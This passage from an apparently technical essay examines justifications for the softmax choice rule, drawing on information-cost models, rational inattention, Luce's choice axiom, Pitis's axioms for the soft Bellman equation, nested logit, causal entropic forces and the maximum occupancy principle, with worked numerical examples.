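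Ortega and Braun also consider an agent that makes a fixed number of draws and keeps the best. With two draws from the three actions, the probabilities are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9. The middle action is three times as likely as the worst, but the best is only 1.67 times as likely as the middle one. A softmax policy would make these ratios equal. They prove that the two rules become exponentially close as β and the number of draws increase together. But both rules then choose the best action almost every time, so the result has little bearing on an agent that still makes mistakes.

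### Paying for information about the world

So far the default has been given, but economists working on rational inattention let the agent choose it. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) models people whose actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity. Here the cost is that of learning about the world, since the agent does not know what its actions are worth and has to decide how much to find out.

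In 2015, Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out what such an agent does when it has a finite list of actions. Before acting it can obtain any kind of signal about the payoffs, however noisy, and it pays

λ × (entropy of its beliefs before the signal − average entropy after it)

The expression in brackets is the mutual information between the signal and the state of the world. Matějka and McKay prove that the best strategy chooses action a in state s with probability

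π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a) exp(U(a,s)/λ)

This is the softmax rule with β = 1/λ. The default π₀(a) is now how often the agent chooses a, averaged over all states, and the agent picks this default to maximise its net value. If the actions look identical beforehand, the default is uniform. Gottwald and Braun reach the same result starting from the KL cost. If an agent uses one default in many situations and chooses it well, its average KL cost becomes mutual information.

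Suppose a mouse values cheese at +1 and no cheese at −1, and loses 1.44 for each nat of information it uses. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse finds it 80% of the time on both. If the cheese is on the left 70% of the time, a mouse with a uniform default still finds it 80% of the time on each side. A rationally inattentive mouse instead goes left 83% of the time. It errs on 5% of trials when the cheese is on the left and 56% when it is on the right. It still finds the cheese 80% of the time overall, but uses 0.11 nats of information instead of 0.19. If the cheese is on the left at least 80% of the time, the rationally inattentive mouse always goes left without looking.

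An optimal default also handles duplicate options. In Matějka and McKay's example, a traveller chooses between a train, a red bus and a blue bus. If the traveller knows that the buses are equally fast, they can ignore the blue one. With a uniform default, adding the blue bus would make the traveller more likely to go by bus.

Matějka and McKay justify the entropy term by supposing that each yes-or-no question the agent asks has a cost. Shannon proved that entropy gives the average number of questions needed to identify a state. This justification works best when the agent can combine many decisions. The 80% mouse uses 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits, per trial, but it can't ask a fraction of a question. It could ask "Is it on the left?" on 60% of trials and guess on the rest, which would also give 80% success. That takes 0.6 questions per trial, more than twice the 0.28 given by the formula.

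How the mouse responds to higher stakes depends on how its information processing is limited. With a fixed penalty per nat, doubling the stakes raises its success rate to 94%, as before. With a fixed capacity of 0.19 nats, as in Sims's model, its success rate stays at 80%. Matějka and McKay point out that their formula describes choices within a single problem under either assumption, because only the penalty for the last unit of information matters there. So a good softmax fit in one experiment does not show that the agent faces a constant penalty per nat.

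### Other ways to charge for a decision

Gottwald and Braun start by assuming only that deciding reduces uncertainty and uses resources. They define an elementary computation as moving a little probability from a less likely option to a more likely one, leaving the others unchanged. Economists call the opposite move a Robin Hood operation. When the default distribution is not uniform, they measure likelihood relative to it. They accept any cost function that increases with every elementary computation.

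Many functions meet this condition, including KL divergence, KL divergence with the distributions in reverse order, and functions that use the squares of the probabilities. For each cost function, the table shows how the three-action agent can reach an expected utility of 1.5 at minimum cost, starting from a uniform default.

| Cost | Worth 0 | Worth 1 | Worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |
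| Squares | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.583 |
| Reversed KL divergence | 0.137 | 0.226 | 0.637 |

Only the policy derived from KL divergence is softmax. The three policies are similar enough that an experimenter would need many trials to tell them apart, but they differ more as performance improves. At an expected utility of 1.9, the probability of the worst action is 0.8% under KL divergence, 2.5% under reverse KL divergence and zero under squares.

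Gottwald and Braun add a further condition, that splitting a decision into stages leaves its total cost unchanged, and prove that KL divergence is the only cost that meets it, apart from a constant factor. Under the other costs of this type, splitting a decision can lower the total cost but never raise it. For example, if choosing one of two options costs 1 under the squares rule, choosing one of eight costs 7 in a single step but only 3 in three halvings. The difference is similar to that between searching for a name in an unsorted list and in a sorted one.

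KL divergence might instead measure only the part of the cost that no better search strategy can remove. Gottwald and Braun raise this possibility but leave open when it holds. Even if it does, the softmax rule would describe an ideally efficient decision-maker, and a real one with additional costs might make different mistakes. Gottwald and Braun also prove that increasing β in the softmax rule raises the cost under every cost function they allow. So β ranks softmax policies by effort whichever of these functions is correct, but it does not determine how much more effort one policy needs than another.

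The link to softmax is just as fragile in rational inattention, where Matějka and McKay say their results "depend crucially on the cost function". *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for given beliefs about the world, other information costs can lead to the choice probabilities of any additive random utility model. In this broad class of models, people choose the option whose utility plus random noise is highest.

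KL divergence also doesn't account for how similar actions are. If a driver's default is to travel at exactly 50 km/h, switching to 51 or to 100 carries the same infinite penalty, because both speeds have zero probability under the default. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) therefore proposes a penalty based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far, so the penalty for switching to 51 is small.

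### Does KL divergence track anything real?

Ortega and Braun's physical argument starts with a single gas molecule in a box. Using a piston to confine the molecule to a fraction p of the original space takes at least −kT log p of work, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. This minimum is proportional to the information gained about the molecule's position, and at room temperature it is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per nat. Because it is only a lower limit, it is of little use for estimating how much energy a particular brain or computer uses.

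They extend the formula to coins, doors and trains by giving each its own constant. But the work need not remain logarithmic. If we want a door closed, we have to push it only when it is open. If it is open three-quarters of the time instead of half, the average work rises by half, while −log p doubles, where p is the probability of finding the door closed.

A similar problem is that KL divergence doesn't measure how much computation a decision takes. It depends only on the distributions at the start and the end. Suppose somebody has to press one of two buttons, each showing a possible answer to a multiplication. Going from an even guess to certainty gives a divergence of log 2 nats for both 2 × 3 and 17 × 23, although the second takes more work. Ortega and Braun left the relation between their KL term and the time and memory that algorithms need to future work.

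*Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) argues that KL divergence can stand in for any resource, because processing more information must use more of that resource. If the amount used is an increasing function of KL divergence, the best policy is still softmax, but β may respond differently when the stakes change. The argument fails if two policies with the same divergence can need different amounts of the resource, as with the two sums.

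Reaction times give this explanation more support. In a classic experiment by psychologist William Hick, average response time rose roughly linearly with the information needed to pick the right response. Going from two equally likely responses to four therefore adds about as much time as going from four to eight. This fits a cost proportional to KL divergence, but not the sampling procedure, which would need an average of two, four and eight draws to guarantee the correct response.

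*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on Hick's finding. It sets reaction time in each state equal to a fixed delay plus a constant times the KL divergence between the policy in that state and the agent's overall distribution of actions. This divergence then helps predict both the agent's choices and the states in which it will respond more slowly. Because the model assumes this relationship, the predicted times support the theory only if they match measured ones. A good match would be stronger evidence for an internal decision cost than choices alone, since an observer's ignorance should not slow the agent down.

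*Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (2026) presents evidence against the usual information cost, which is based on KL divergence. It builds on *Modeling information acquisition* (2025), which develops costs based on other divergences, and uses a family of costs with one adjustable number, α, which is −1 for KL divergence and 1 for its reverse. The data come from experiments by Dean and Neligh, whose subjects responded less to incentives than the usual cost predicts. When the weight on the information cost can vary from person to person but α is the same for everyone, the estimate of α is about 3. An internal cost may still explain these subjects' mistakes, but it does not appear to be the cost that produces the softmax rule.

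## Do axioms of choice single out the softmax rule?

One can also argue for the softmax rule by stating axioms that an agent's choices ought to meet and proving that only this rule meets them. This avoids measuring the resources a decision uses. But the entropy bonus in the soft Bellman equation seems to violate the independence axiom, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. If someone prefers tea to coffee, the independence axiom requires them also to prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water. Together with the other axioms, it makes the value of a lottery the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.

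The agent in the earlier example has three actions worth 0, 1 and 2 and a β of 0.83. The soft Bellman equation values the agent's own choice among them at 2.58. If a machine picked the action with the same probabilities, the lottery would be worth the probability-weighted average, 1.50.

Dropping the bonus creates other problems. Without it, the choice is worth 1.50, while having only the best action is worth 2, so the agent would be better off with fewer options. Raising the worst action's value from 0 to 0.1 would even lower the average slightly, because the agent would take that action more often.

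### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the relative probability of choosing two options should not depend on what else is available. Someone who picks tea twice as often as coffee when those are the only drinks should still do so when milk is also offered. Economists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Luce proved that it holds exactly when each option has a fixed weight and people choose it with probability proportional to that weight.

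Luce's axiom alone does not connect the weights to utility. Pitis strengthens it by assuming that the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values. Write ψ(d) for the ratio when one action is worth d more than the other. If a is worth d₁ more than b, and b is worth d₂ more than c, the ratio of a to c is the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c:

ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂)

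The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd), which give the softmax rule. In the example, an advantage of 1 makes an action 2.303 times as probable, so an advantage of 2 must make it 2.303², or 5.30, times as probable.

The argument works only with at least three actions. With two, the axiom allows any rule that favours the better action more as its advantage grows, so it gives no reason to use the softmax formula for a mouse that can only go left or right.

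The agent that takes the best action half the time and otherwise acts at random breaks Luce's axiom. The other two actions are equally probable while the best one is available, but the middle one becomes three times as probable as the worst when the best is removed. Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a plausible value for each action from its beliefs and takes the action with the highest value, can also break the axiom. In Pitis's example, action a is worth 2 or 5 and action b is worth 0 or 4, with equal odds, and action c is certainly worth 3. The agent takes a three times as often as b when c is unavailable, but only twice as often when c is available, because c has the highest value in one of the cases where the agent would otherwise have taken a. Thompson sampling is a reasonable way to act under uncertainty, so breaking Luce's axiom is not always a fault.

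### Gumbel noise

Luce's axiom does not explain why choices vary. To explain this, the psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed in 1927 that each option has a fixed value plus random noise, and that a person picks the option with the highest total. Thurstone assumed that the noise was normal, and Luce found that his axiom made almost identical predictions for pairs of options. Holman and Marley later showed that the two theories agree exactly, for any number of options, if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution. The standard Gumbel distribution gives values below x a probability of exp(−exp(−x)).

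Adding Gumbel noise to each option's utility and picking the highest total is equivalent to a race in which each option has a constant chance per second of finishing, proportional to exp(βU). For the three actions, these rates are in the ratio 1 : 2.303 : 5.303, so the best action wins with probability 5.303/8.606, or 0.616, as under the softmax rule. Adding a fourth option would lower the other three's chances of winning but leave the ratios between them unchanged.

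*The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) proved that only Gumbel noise produces the softmax rule when there are at least three options and the noise is independent and identically distributed across them. With only two options, other distributions make the same predictions.

Yellott also showed that Gumbel noise follows from a weaker condition than Luce's axiom, namely that choice probabilities stay the same when every option is duplicated the same number of times. For example, someone choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk should presumably be just as likely to choose coffee if there were ten identical servings of each. The highest of ten Gumbel-distributed values has the same distribution as a single one, shifted by a constant, so the extra servings shift the values of all three drinks equally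 and the probabilities don't change. With normal noise, the highest of ten values varies less than a single value, so the extra servings would make the preferred drink more likely to be chosen.

Gumbel noise can also explain the entropy bonus without conflicting with the independence axiom. Suppose the noise is a real part of each action's value, which the agent can see and the observer cannot. The agent then always takes the best action, and if the noise averages zero, it gets 2.58 on average in the three-action example. The bonus is what it gains by taking whichever action is unusually good at the time. But if the noise consists of errors of judgement, the agent expects 2.58 on average and gets only 1.50.

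### Chance and choice

Pitis resolves the conflict by applying the independence axiom only to chance events, which the world settles, and not to the agent's own random choices. The axiom then covers lotteries over fixed plans, each specifying what the agent will do in every situation. Pitis argues that an agent should value choosing for itself at least as much as facing a lottery that imposes the same actions with the same probabilities, because only an agent that chooses can still do something else.

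Combined with a requirement that preferences stay consistent over time, the restricted axiom gives the ordinary Bellman relation for fixed plans, with the value of later states multiplied by a discount factor. Pitis assumes that this also holds when the agent will choose at random in those states. What such a random choice is worth remains open, and Pitis settles it with four conditions:

- Policy independence: the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values.
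- Policy monotonicity: a better action has a higher probability.
- Value independence: an action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were unavailable.
- Value monotonicity: improving an action never lowers the value of the choice.

Pitis proves that an agent with at least three actions and discount factors below 1 meets these conditions if and only if, for some positive β, it follows the softmax policy and values its choices by the soft Bellman equation.

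The table shows how much the three-action agent would lose if any one action were unavailable. The last column gives the loss if a choice were worth only the average value of its actions.

| Action removed | Probability | Value of remaining choice | Loss | Loss without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 0 | 0.116 | 2.43 | 0.15 | −0.20 |
| Worth 1 | 0.268 | 2.21 | 0.37 | −0.18 |
| Worth 2 | 0.616 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 0.80 |

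With the bonus, the agent loses more when a more probable action disappears, but without it, the agent gains when either of the weaker actions disappears. Pitis uses equally good actions to show that averages also break value independence. Removing one never changes the average, but each action has a probability of 1/2 when there are two and 1/3 when there are three. An agent that always takes the best action satisfies value independence except when actions tie, but it breaks policy monotonicity because it gives all inferior actions the same probability, zero.

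The proof obtains the softmax policy from the functional equation for ψ and then works out what a choice is worth. Let f(p) be the value lost by removing an action of probability p. Suppose there are two actions, worth q₁ and q₂, with probabilities p and 1 − p. Removing either one leaves the other, so the choice is worth q₁ + f(1 − p) and also q₂ + f(p). Therefore

f(p) − f(1 − p) = q₁ − q₂ = (1/β) log [p/(1 − p)]

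With three actions, we can start from one and add the other two in either order. The total must be the same, which gives a second equation for f. Both equations hold if

f(p) = −(1/β) log(1 − p)

To show that no other function works, Pitis takes the difference h between any other solution and this one. It is continuous, and it is zero at p = 0. Suppose its highest value were positive and occurred at p₀. The three-action equation would then force h to have the same value at the smaller probability p₀(1 − p₀). Repeating the step gives probabilities that approach zero (for example, 0.5, 0.25, 0.19 and so on), so by continuity h would also have that positive value at p = 0, which contradicts h being zero there. The same argument rules out negative values.

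Adding up the losses gives the value of the whole choice. With only the action worth 2 available, the choice is worth 2. Adding the action worth 1, which is then chosen with probability 0.303, raises the value by 0.43, and adding the action worth 0 raises it by another 0.15, to 2.58. In general the sum is (1/β) log Σ exp(βq), and substituting it into the Bellman relation completes the proof.

The entropy bonus therefore follows from conditions that don't involve entropy or a penalty for thinking. It represents the value of having options, and it is large when several actions are about equally good and close to zero when one is much better than the rest.

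### How much is a choice worth?

Value independence does much of the work in this proof, as Pitis acknowledges. Without it, the same softmax choices are compatible with different values for having a choice. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, study agents that follow the softmax rule but may dislike long menus. With β = 1, such an agent values a choice among n actions at

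log Σ exp(q) − κ log n

where κ measures its aversion to choice. When κ is 0, this is the usual soft value. When κ is 1, two equally good options are worth no more than one. In the earlier choice between a corridor to the cheese and a junction with one empty exit, and ignoring discounting, a mouse with κ = 0 goes to the junction 58% of the time, like one that values options. A mouse with κ = 1 goes there 41% of the time, like one that pays for deciding. Once at the junction, both mice take the exit with the cheese 73% of the time, so their choices there do not reveal κ.

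Value independence excludes every κ except 0. With any other κ, the loss from removing an action depends on how many actions there are as well as on that action's probability. Fudenberg and Strzalecki give a reason to allow other values. An agent with κ = 0 enjoys making decisions and discounts the future, so it prefers to make them early. An agent with κ of 1 or more would rather put them off, as people often do.

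Pitis shows that either of two other assumptions could replace the conditions on value. One is that a tiny improvement in an action raises the value of the choice by that improvement times the action's probability. The other is that the agent maximises its average utility minus a sum of penalties, where each action's penalty depends only on its probability. Given the rest of the theorem's assumptions, each is equivalent to the conditions it replaces. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) gives conditions under which an agent's choices satisfy the second assumption, and Luce's axiom then leaves entropy as the only possible penalty. Neither the two assumptions nor the original conditions explain why having a choice is valuable, which Pitis takes as a premise.

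### Other entropies

Tsallis entropies are a family of alternatives to ordinary entropy, with one adjustable number q:

H_q(p) = (1 − Σ p(x)^q) / (q − 1)

As q approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary entropy. At q = 2 it is 1 − Σ p(x)², and the best policy is the one derived from the "squares" cost in the previous section. With q = 2 and β = 1, an agent choosing between actions worth 1 and 0 takes the better one three times as often. If a third action worth 0.5 becomes available, the agent takes the action worth 1 seven times as often as the action worth 0. If the third action is instead worth 1, the agent never takes the action worth 0.

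Pitis tested the family by fixing two actions' values at 1 and 0 and drawing the other actions' values at random between −3 and 3, with 500 draws for each q and with five and ten actions in total. The ratio of the two fixed actions' probabilities stayed constant only at q = 1. This illustrates the theorem but does not show that an agent ought to obey Luce's axiom. An engineer who wants a robot to avoid bad actions entirely might prefer q = 2.

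### What the axioms say about β

The axioms do not fix the value of β. Pitis also proves that the reward an agent earns, without the bonus, never falls as β rises. Therefore, a designer who cares only about reward and has already found the soft Bellman solution has no reason to keep β finite.

A low β can also leave the soft Bellman equation without a solution. Pitis's example has one state and two actions. The safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5, while the risky one has a reward of −25 and a discount factor of 2. Always taking the safe action has a value of 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Taking the risky action once and the safe action from then on has a value of −25 + 2 × 20 = 15. But a softmax agent always gives the risky action some probability. The agent's value is 20.4 at β = 0.5 and 21.3 at β = 0.4. Below a β of about 0.38, the equation has no solution, because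 putting any value into it produces a higher one.

The main theorem assumes discount factors below 1, so it does not cover this example. Pitis also proves that the equation has exactly one solution at every β if the far future stops mattering under every policy. That condition fails here because an agent that always took the risky action would care more about each step than about the one before.

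### Ten paraphrases and one distinct reply

Luce's axiom gives implausible results when some options are nearly the same. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, and *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2021) illustrates it with the train, red bus and blue bus example that Matějka and McKay also use. If a commuter who doesn't care about colour is equally likely to take the train or the red bus, adding the blue bus should leave the train's probability at 50%. But Luce's axiom requires the train and the red bus to remain equally probable, so each of the three options gets 1/3.

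In Pitis's version, a language model chooses among eleven replies of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The softmax rule gives each reply a probability of 1/11, so the model chooses one of the paraphrases 91% of the time and the distinct reply 9%. Yellott's example avoids this problem because it has the same number of servings of each drink.

Duplicates also distort the value of the choice. At β = 1, having ten equally good wordings is worth log 10, or about 2.3, more than having one. This difference is hard to regard as the value of having options, because all ten replies mean the same thing.

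One could instead use a reference distribution that gives the distinct reply probability 0.5 and each paraphrase 0.05. But adding an eleventh paraphrase would require a new reference distribution, and the ratio between the probabilities of the distinct reply and each existing paraphrase would change, contrary to Luce's axiom.

The usual repair is nested logit, in which the agent first chooses a group of similar actions, called a nest, and then an action within it. Inside nest k, the agent follows a softmax rule with inverse temperature β_k. The nest as a whole is worth

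V_k = (1/β_k) log Σ exp(β_k Q(a))

The agent chooses between nests with probabilities proportional to exp(μV_k), where μ is a separate inverse temperature. If μ equals every β_k, this is the ordinary softmax rule. When β_k is higher than μ, extra paraphrases mostly take probability from one another.

| β_k divided by μ | Some paraphrase | Distinct reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 24% |
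| 10 | 56% | 44% |
| ∞ | 50% | 50% |

Kovach and Tserenjigmid keep part of Luce's axiom. They call two options similar if the ratio of their choice probabilities never depends on what else is available. They require the ratio of any two options to stay the same when a third option is added that is similar to both or to neither. Adding the train therefore cannot change the ratio between the two buses, since it is similar to neither, but adding the blue bus can change the ratio between the red bus and the train, since it is similar only to the red bus. They prove that this condition leads to choice by nests, although nested logit needs a further condition on how attractive each nest is.

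An observer can use this definition of similarity to infer the nests from choices instead of guessing them, but each option can belong to only one nest. If options can belong to several nests without other restrictions, the model can fit any set of choices.

### Separate decisions

*A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2023) replaces Luce's axiom with a condition on unrelated decisions. Suppose a driver chooses one trip in the morning and another in the afternoon, and the payoffs add up. The condition requires the predicted morning choice to be the same whether or not the model includes the afternoon. If the two choices must also be statistically independent, softmax is the only rule that meets the condition, changes smoothly with the payoffs and never makes a better action less probable than a worse one.

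The reasoning resembles the argument for Luce's exponential. If a driver makes two independent decisions, each between trips paying 0 and 1, and takes the better trip with probability 2/3, they choose the better trip both times with probability 4/9 and the worse trip both times with probability 1/9. Each additional unit of total payoff doubles the probability, so a gain of 2 quadruples it. The condition is restrictive even for a single decision. If a driver chooses among payoffs of 0, 2 and 7 and takes the worst 5% of the time, they must take the best 83.8% of the time.

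If the choices need not be statistically independent, mixtures of softmax rules, in which β varies from day to day or driver to driver, also qualify. Such mixtures can break Luce's axiom. Suppose half of a group of drivers choose at random and the other half almost always take the best trip. As a group, they behave almost exactly like the agent that takes the best action half the time and otherwise acts at random, and that agent breaks the axiom. An observer who pools the drivers' records should therefore expect violations even though every driver follows a softmax rule.

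### A design choice or a description?

Luce wanted to model how people choose, whereas Pitis uses the axioms to decide how an artificial agent should choose. Their main attraction for a designer is that actions can be added or removed without recalibrating the agent's preferences among the others. This is a good reason to use the softmax rule if the actions are genuinely different and the agent has to be random, but it is no reason to make the agent random. A designer who wants softmax choices can also still reject the entropy bonus.

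Pitis sees further support in the number of separate derivations of the same formula, including those from rational inattention and from Shore and Johnson's axioms for inference. But several rely on similar assumptions. Luce's ratios and the probabilities in separate decisions both multiply as differences in value add, and Ortega and Braun's costs add as probabilities multiply. Each of these assumptions leads to an exponential or a logarithm, so the derivations' agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears.

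As a description of an agent, Luce's axiom predicts that adding or removing an option will not change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two others. An experimenter can test this by changing the menu. Fitting a softmax curve to choices from a single menu does not test it, because any set of positive probabilities fits the formula for some set of values.

An observer who uses the softmax rule only because they know nothing beyond the agent's average success does not need these axioms. If they learned that the agent treats ten paraphrases as a single option, they would add this fact as a constraint and maximise entropy again.

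## Can an agent be defined as something that maximises entropy?

Some researchers have proposed that agents act to keep as many futures open as possible, and seek food and safety only because death would eliminate those futures. This would explain why a system should have a utility function, which the softmax rule requires but doesn't explain.

### Causal entropic forces

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its molecules have more possible arrangements when it is slack. Physicists call this an entropic force, and calculate it as temperature times the rate at which entropy rises with position. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, replaced the entropy of the present arrangement with the entropy of the paths a system might follow over a future period τ:

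S_c(x, τ) = −k Σ P(path | x) log P(path | x)

F = T_c × (rate at which S_c rises with x)

Here x is the present state, k is Boltzmann's constant and T_c sets the strength of the force. For continuous motion, the sum becomes an integral. The force pushes the system towards states from which its future is more varied.

Suppose a particle takes two random steps in a corridor of five squares. It moves left or right with equal probability, except at either end, where it has to turn back.

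| Starting square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 1.04 | 0.69 |

With k and T_c both set to 1, the force is 0.35 per square towards the middle.

In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, a particle in a box likewise moved to the centre. When they applied the force to a cart with a pole hanging from it, the cart swung the pole up and balanced it. They explain that the cart can easily move an upright pole to any other angle. In all their simulations, interesting behaviour appeared only when the force was strong compared with the system's own energy and τ was long compared with the time its own movements took. For the pole, the force had to supply enough energy to lift it, and τ had to be longer than the pole takes to swing through a half circle.

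Another simulation imitated tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows. A large disc represented the animal, and a small disc lay in a tube too narrow for the large one to enter. The large disc knocked a second small disc into the tube, which freed the first small disc. The path entropy covers the movements of every object, not only the one under the force, so freeing a disc adds possible futures. In a similar test of cooperation, two discs in separate compartments together pulled both ends of a string and brought a third disc within reach.

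The science writer Philip Ball (2013) pointed out that the researchers imposed the force and that nothing in these systems produces it. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that natural selection could favour agents that behave as if the force existed, and that such agents might estimate it by sampling possible futures from a learned model of their world.

### Is the force zero?

Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, argues that the published formula gives no force at all in these simulations. The argument treats time as a series of short steps:

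1. The next state depends only on the current one, so the entropy of a path is the sum of the average entropies of its steps.
2. At each step, the system's own dynamics move it by a definite amount, and Gaussian noise spreads the result around that point.
3. The entropy of a Gaussian distribution depends on its width and not on where its centre is.
4. The noise has the same width in every state, so each step adds the same entropy wherever the system is.
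5. The path entropy is therefore equal for all starting states, and the force is zero.

The force in the corridor depends on how the walls behave. If a particle that tries to leave stays where it is, it has two equally likely outcomes at the ends as well, so the path entropy is 1.39 from every square and the force disappears. Kappen accepts that absorbing walls could produce a force, but the simulated walls are elastic. A path that bounces off an elastic wall mirrors the path that would have passed through it, so in Kappen's view bouncing leaves the entropy unchanged.

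Shrinking the time steps to zero does not help, because the path entropy then diverges. Entropy measured relative to some other process could depend on the starting state, but Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify such a process. Kappen allows that hidden variables might explain the tool and string results, since step 1 can fail when some objects are unobserved, but they would not explain the particle or pole results. Wissner-Gross and Freer appear not to have published a reply. If Kappen is right, the behaviour in their simulations must come from something the formula leaves out, so the simulations are poor evidence for the principle.

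Counting futures does not have to involve a force. Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, use the idea to describe an observer's ignorance, treating every available future path as equally likely. Suppose eight animals choose between two doors, one leading to four further options and the other to one, and nobody knows which is which. Each animal takes the door with four options with probability 4/5. Averaging over the two possibilities gives a 17% chance that all eight choose the same door, compared with 0.8% if each tossed a coin. Mann and Garnett use this to explain why groups stay together. They state that the animals are not trying to maximise entropy, although evolution may have favoured social rules that tend to raise it. Successfully predicting how herds behave would therefore not show that maximising entropy is an agent's aim.

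### The maximum occupancy principle

In the corridor whose ends force the particle to turn back, there is a force because the number of options varies from place to place. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, build a theory of behaviour on such differences. Their agent chooses its policy to maximise

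E[Σ γᵗ (H(action | state) + w H(next state | state, action))]

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The weight w, written as β in the paper, sets how much the agent values unpredictable responses from the world. In most of the paper's simulations w is 0, so the agent values only the randomness of its own actions.

They call the quantity the agent maximises occupancy, and they derive entropy as its measure. A move with probability p adds an amount C(p), which must change smoothly with p and be larger for rarer moves. The occupancy of a two-step path must also equal the sum of the average amounts its steps add. They prove that only C(p) = −k log p, with k positive, meets these conditions. If C(p) were 1 − p, for example, two successive fair coin tosses would add 0.5 each, or 1 in total. But each of the four possible paths has probability 1/4, so the path would add only 0.75. With the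 logarithm, both calculations give k log 4.

This establishes how to measure occupancy but gives no reason for an agent to seek it. The conditions also give equal weight to actions and the resulting states, and to all times, whereas the agent's objective discounts the future and usually leaves out the entropy of states.

The best policy follows from a value equation:

V(s) = log Σ exp[w H(next state | s, a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')]

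This is the soft Bellman equation with β = 1, a discount factor, and w H in place of reward, so the best policy is again softmax. When w is 0, the term that replaces reward is zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution and that repeated substitution converges to it from any starting values.

Maximising entropy differs in an important way from minimising KL divergence from uniform choice. An agent with no reward that is penalised only for this divergence incurs no penalty if it always acts at random. It would therefore walk randomly even beside a cliff, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out. The entropy of a choice among n actions is log n minus the divergence, and the log n term makes an entropy-maximising agent prefer places with more options.

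### Why the agent avoids death

In these models, a dead agent has only one action, "stay", which it repeats forever. Its entropy is zero at every step, so death has a value of zero.

Suppose an agent on a ledge can step back to safe ground or step off and die. On safe ground it always has two harmless actions, so the value of being there is V = log 2 + γV, which gives V = log 2 / (1 − γ). With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, this is 6.93. The odds of stepping back are exp(0.9 × 6.93) to 1, or 512 to 1. The agent steps off about once in 513 times, even though it receives no reward for living.

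The agent's caution depends on how far ahead it looks. With γ = 0.5, the odds against stepping off fall to 2 to 1, so it steps off one time in three.

### What the simulated agents do

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues placed an agent in a grid of four rooms, each with food in one corner. Away from the walls, it had nine possible actions. Every step used one unit of energy, a visit to food restored 10, and the agent could store up to 100. Over 50,000 steps, it repeatedly built up energy and explored all four rooms. When its energy ran low, it went to the food with almost no randomness. They compared it with an agent that was rewarded for food and acted at random on a fixed share of steps, which they set so that the two agents lived equally long. This second agent spent most of its time near one food source. A random walker starved before it had seen much of the grid.

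In another grid, a cat chased a mouse that maximised the entropy of its future actions. The mouse often led the cat round an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. This mouse went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded for survival went clockwise in up to 90% of cases.

In a simulation of a cart and pole, the run ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart hit a border. The agent kept the pole swinging within these limits, whereas Wissner-Gross and Freer's causal entropic force held it upright. An upright pole has many possible futures, but an agent that values the randomness of every action along the way has to use them. The same approach also scaled to a simulated four-legged robot, which learned to stand, walk and sometimes jump without any reward.

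Raising w makes the agent seek unpredictable surroundings. In one simulation, an agent could use a lever to open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With w = 0, the fence was open about half the time, because the agent used the lever only to vary its own actions. With w = 1, the fence was almost always open. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism, but the agent values the pet's freedom only as a source of unpredictability. A positive w also attracted agents to a room where their actions had random results, unless they looked far enough ahead to see that they could not reliably find food there.

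### When the agent cannot see the food

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to worlds with hidden states. The agent's beliefs about what it cannot see become part of its state, and the value equation otherwise stays the same.

Their test used a 5 by 5 grid with food sources in opposite corners. At each step, a full source had a 20% chance of emptying and an empty one a 20% chance of refilling. The agent could tell whether a source was full only by standing on it. After it left a full source, its belief that the source was still full fell to 80%, then 68%, then 61%, and so on towards 50%. The agent could store 30 units of energy, and food provided 15. When it had more than about 15 units, it moved freely between the sources, and below that it headed for food.

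An entropy-maximising agent was compared with an active inference agent, which tries to stay in preferred states and reduce its uncertainty. A setting d controls how consistently the active inference agent takes its best action. At d = 0.8, the two agents lived about equally long and chose their actions about equally randomly, but they spent their time differently.

| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference, d = 0.8 |
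|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time at least two steps from food | 42% | 22% |

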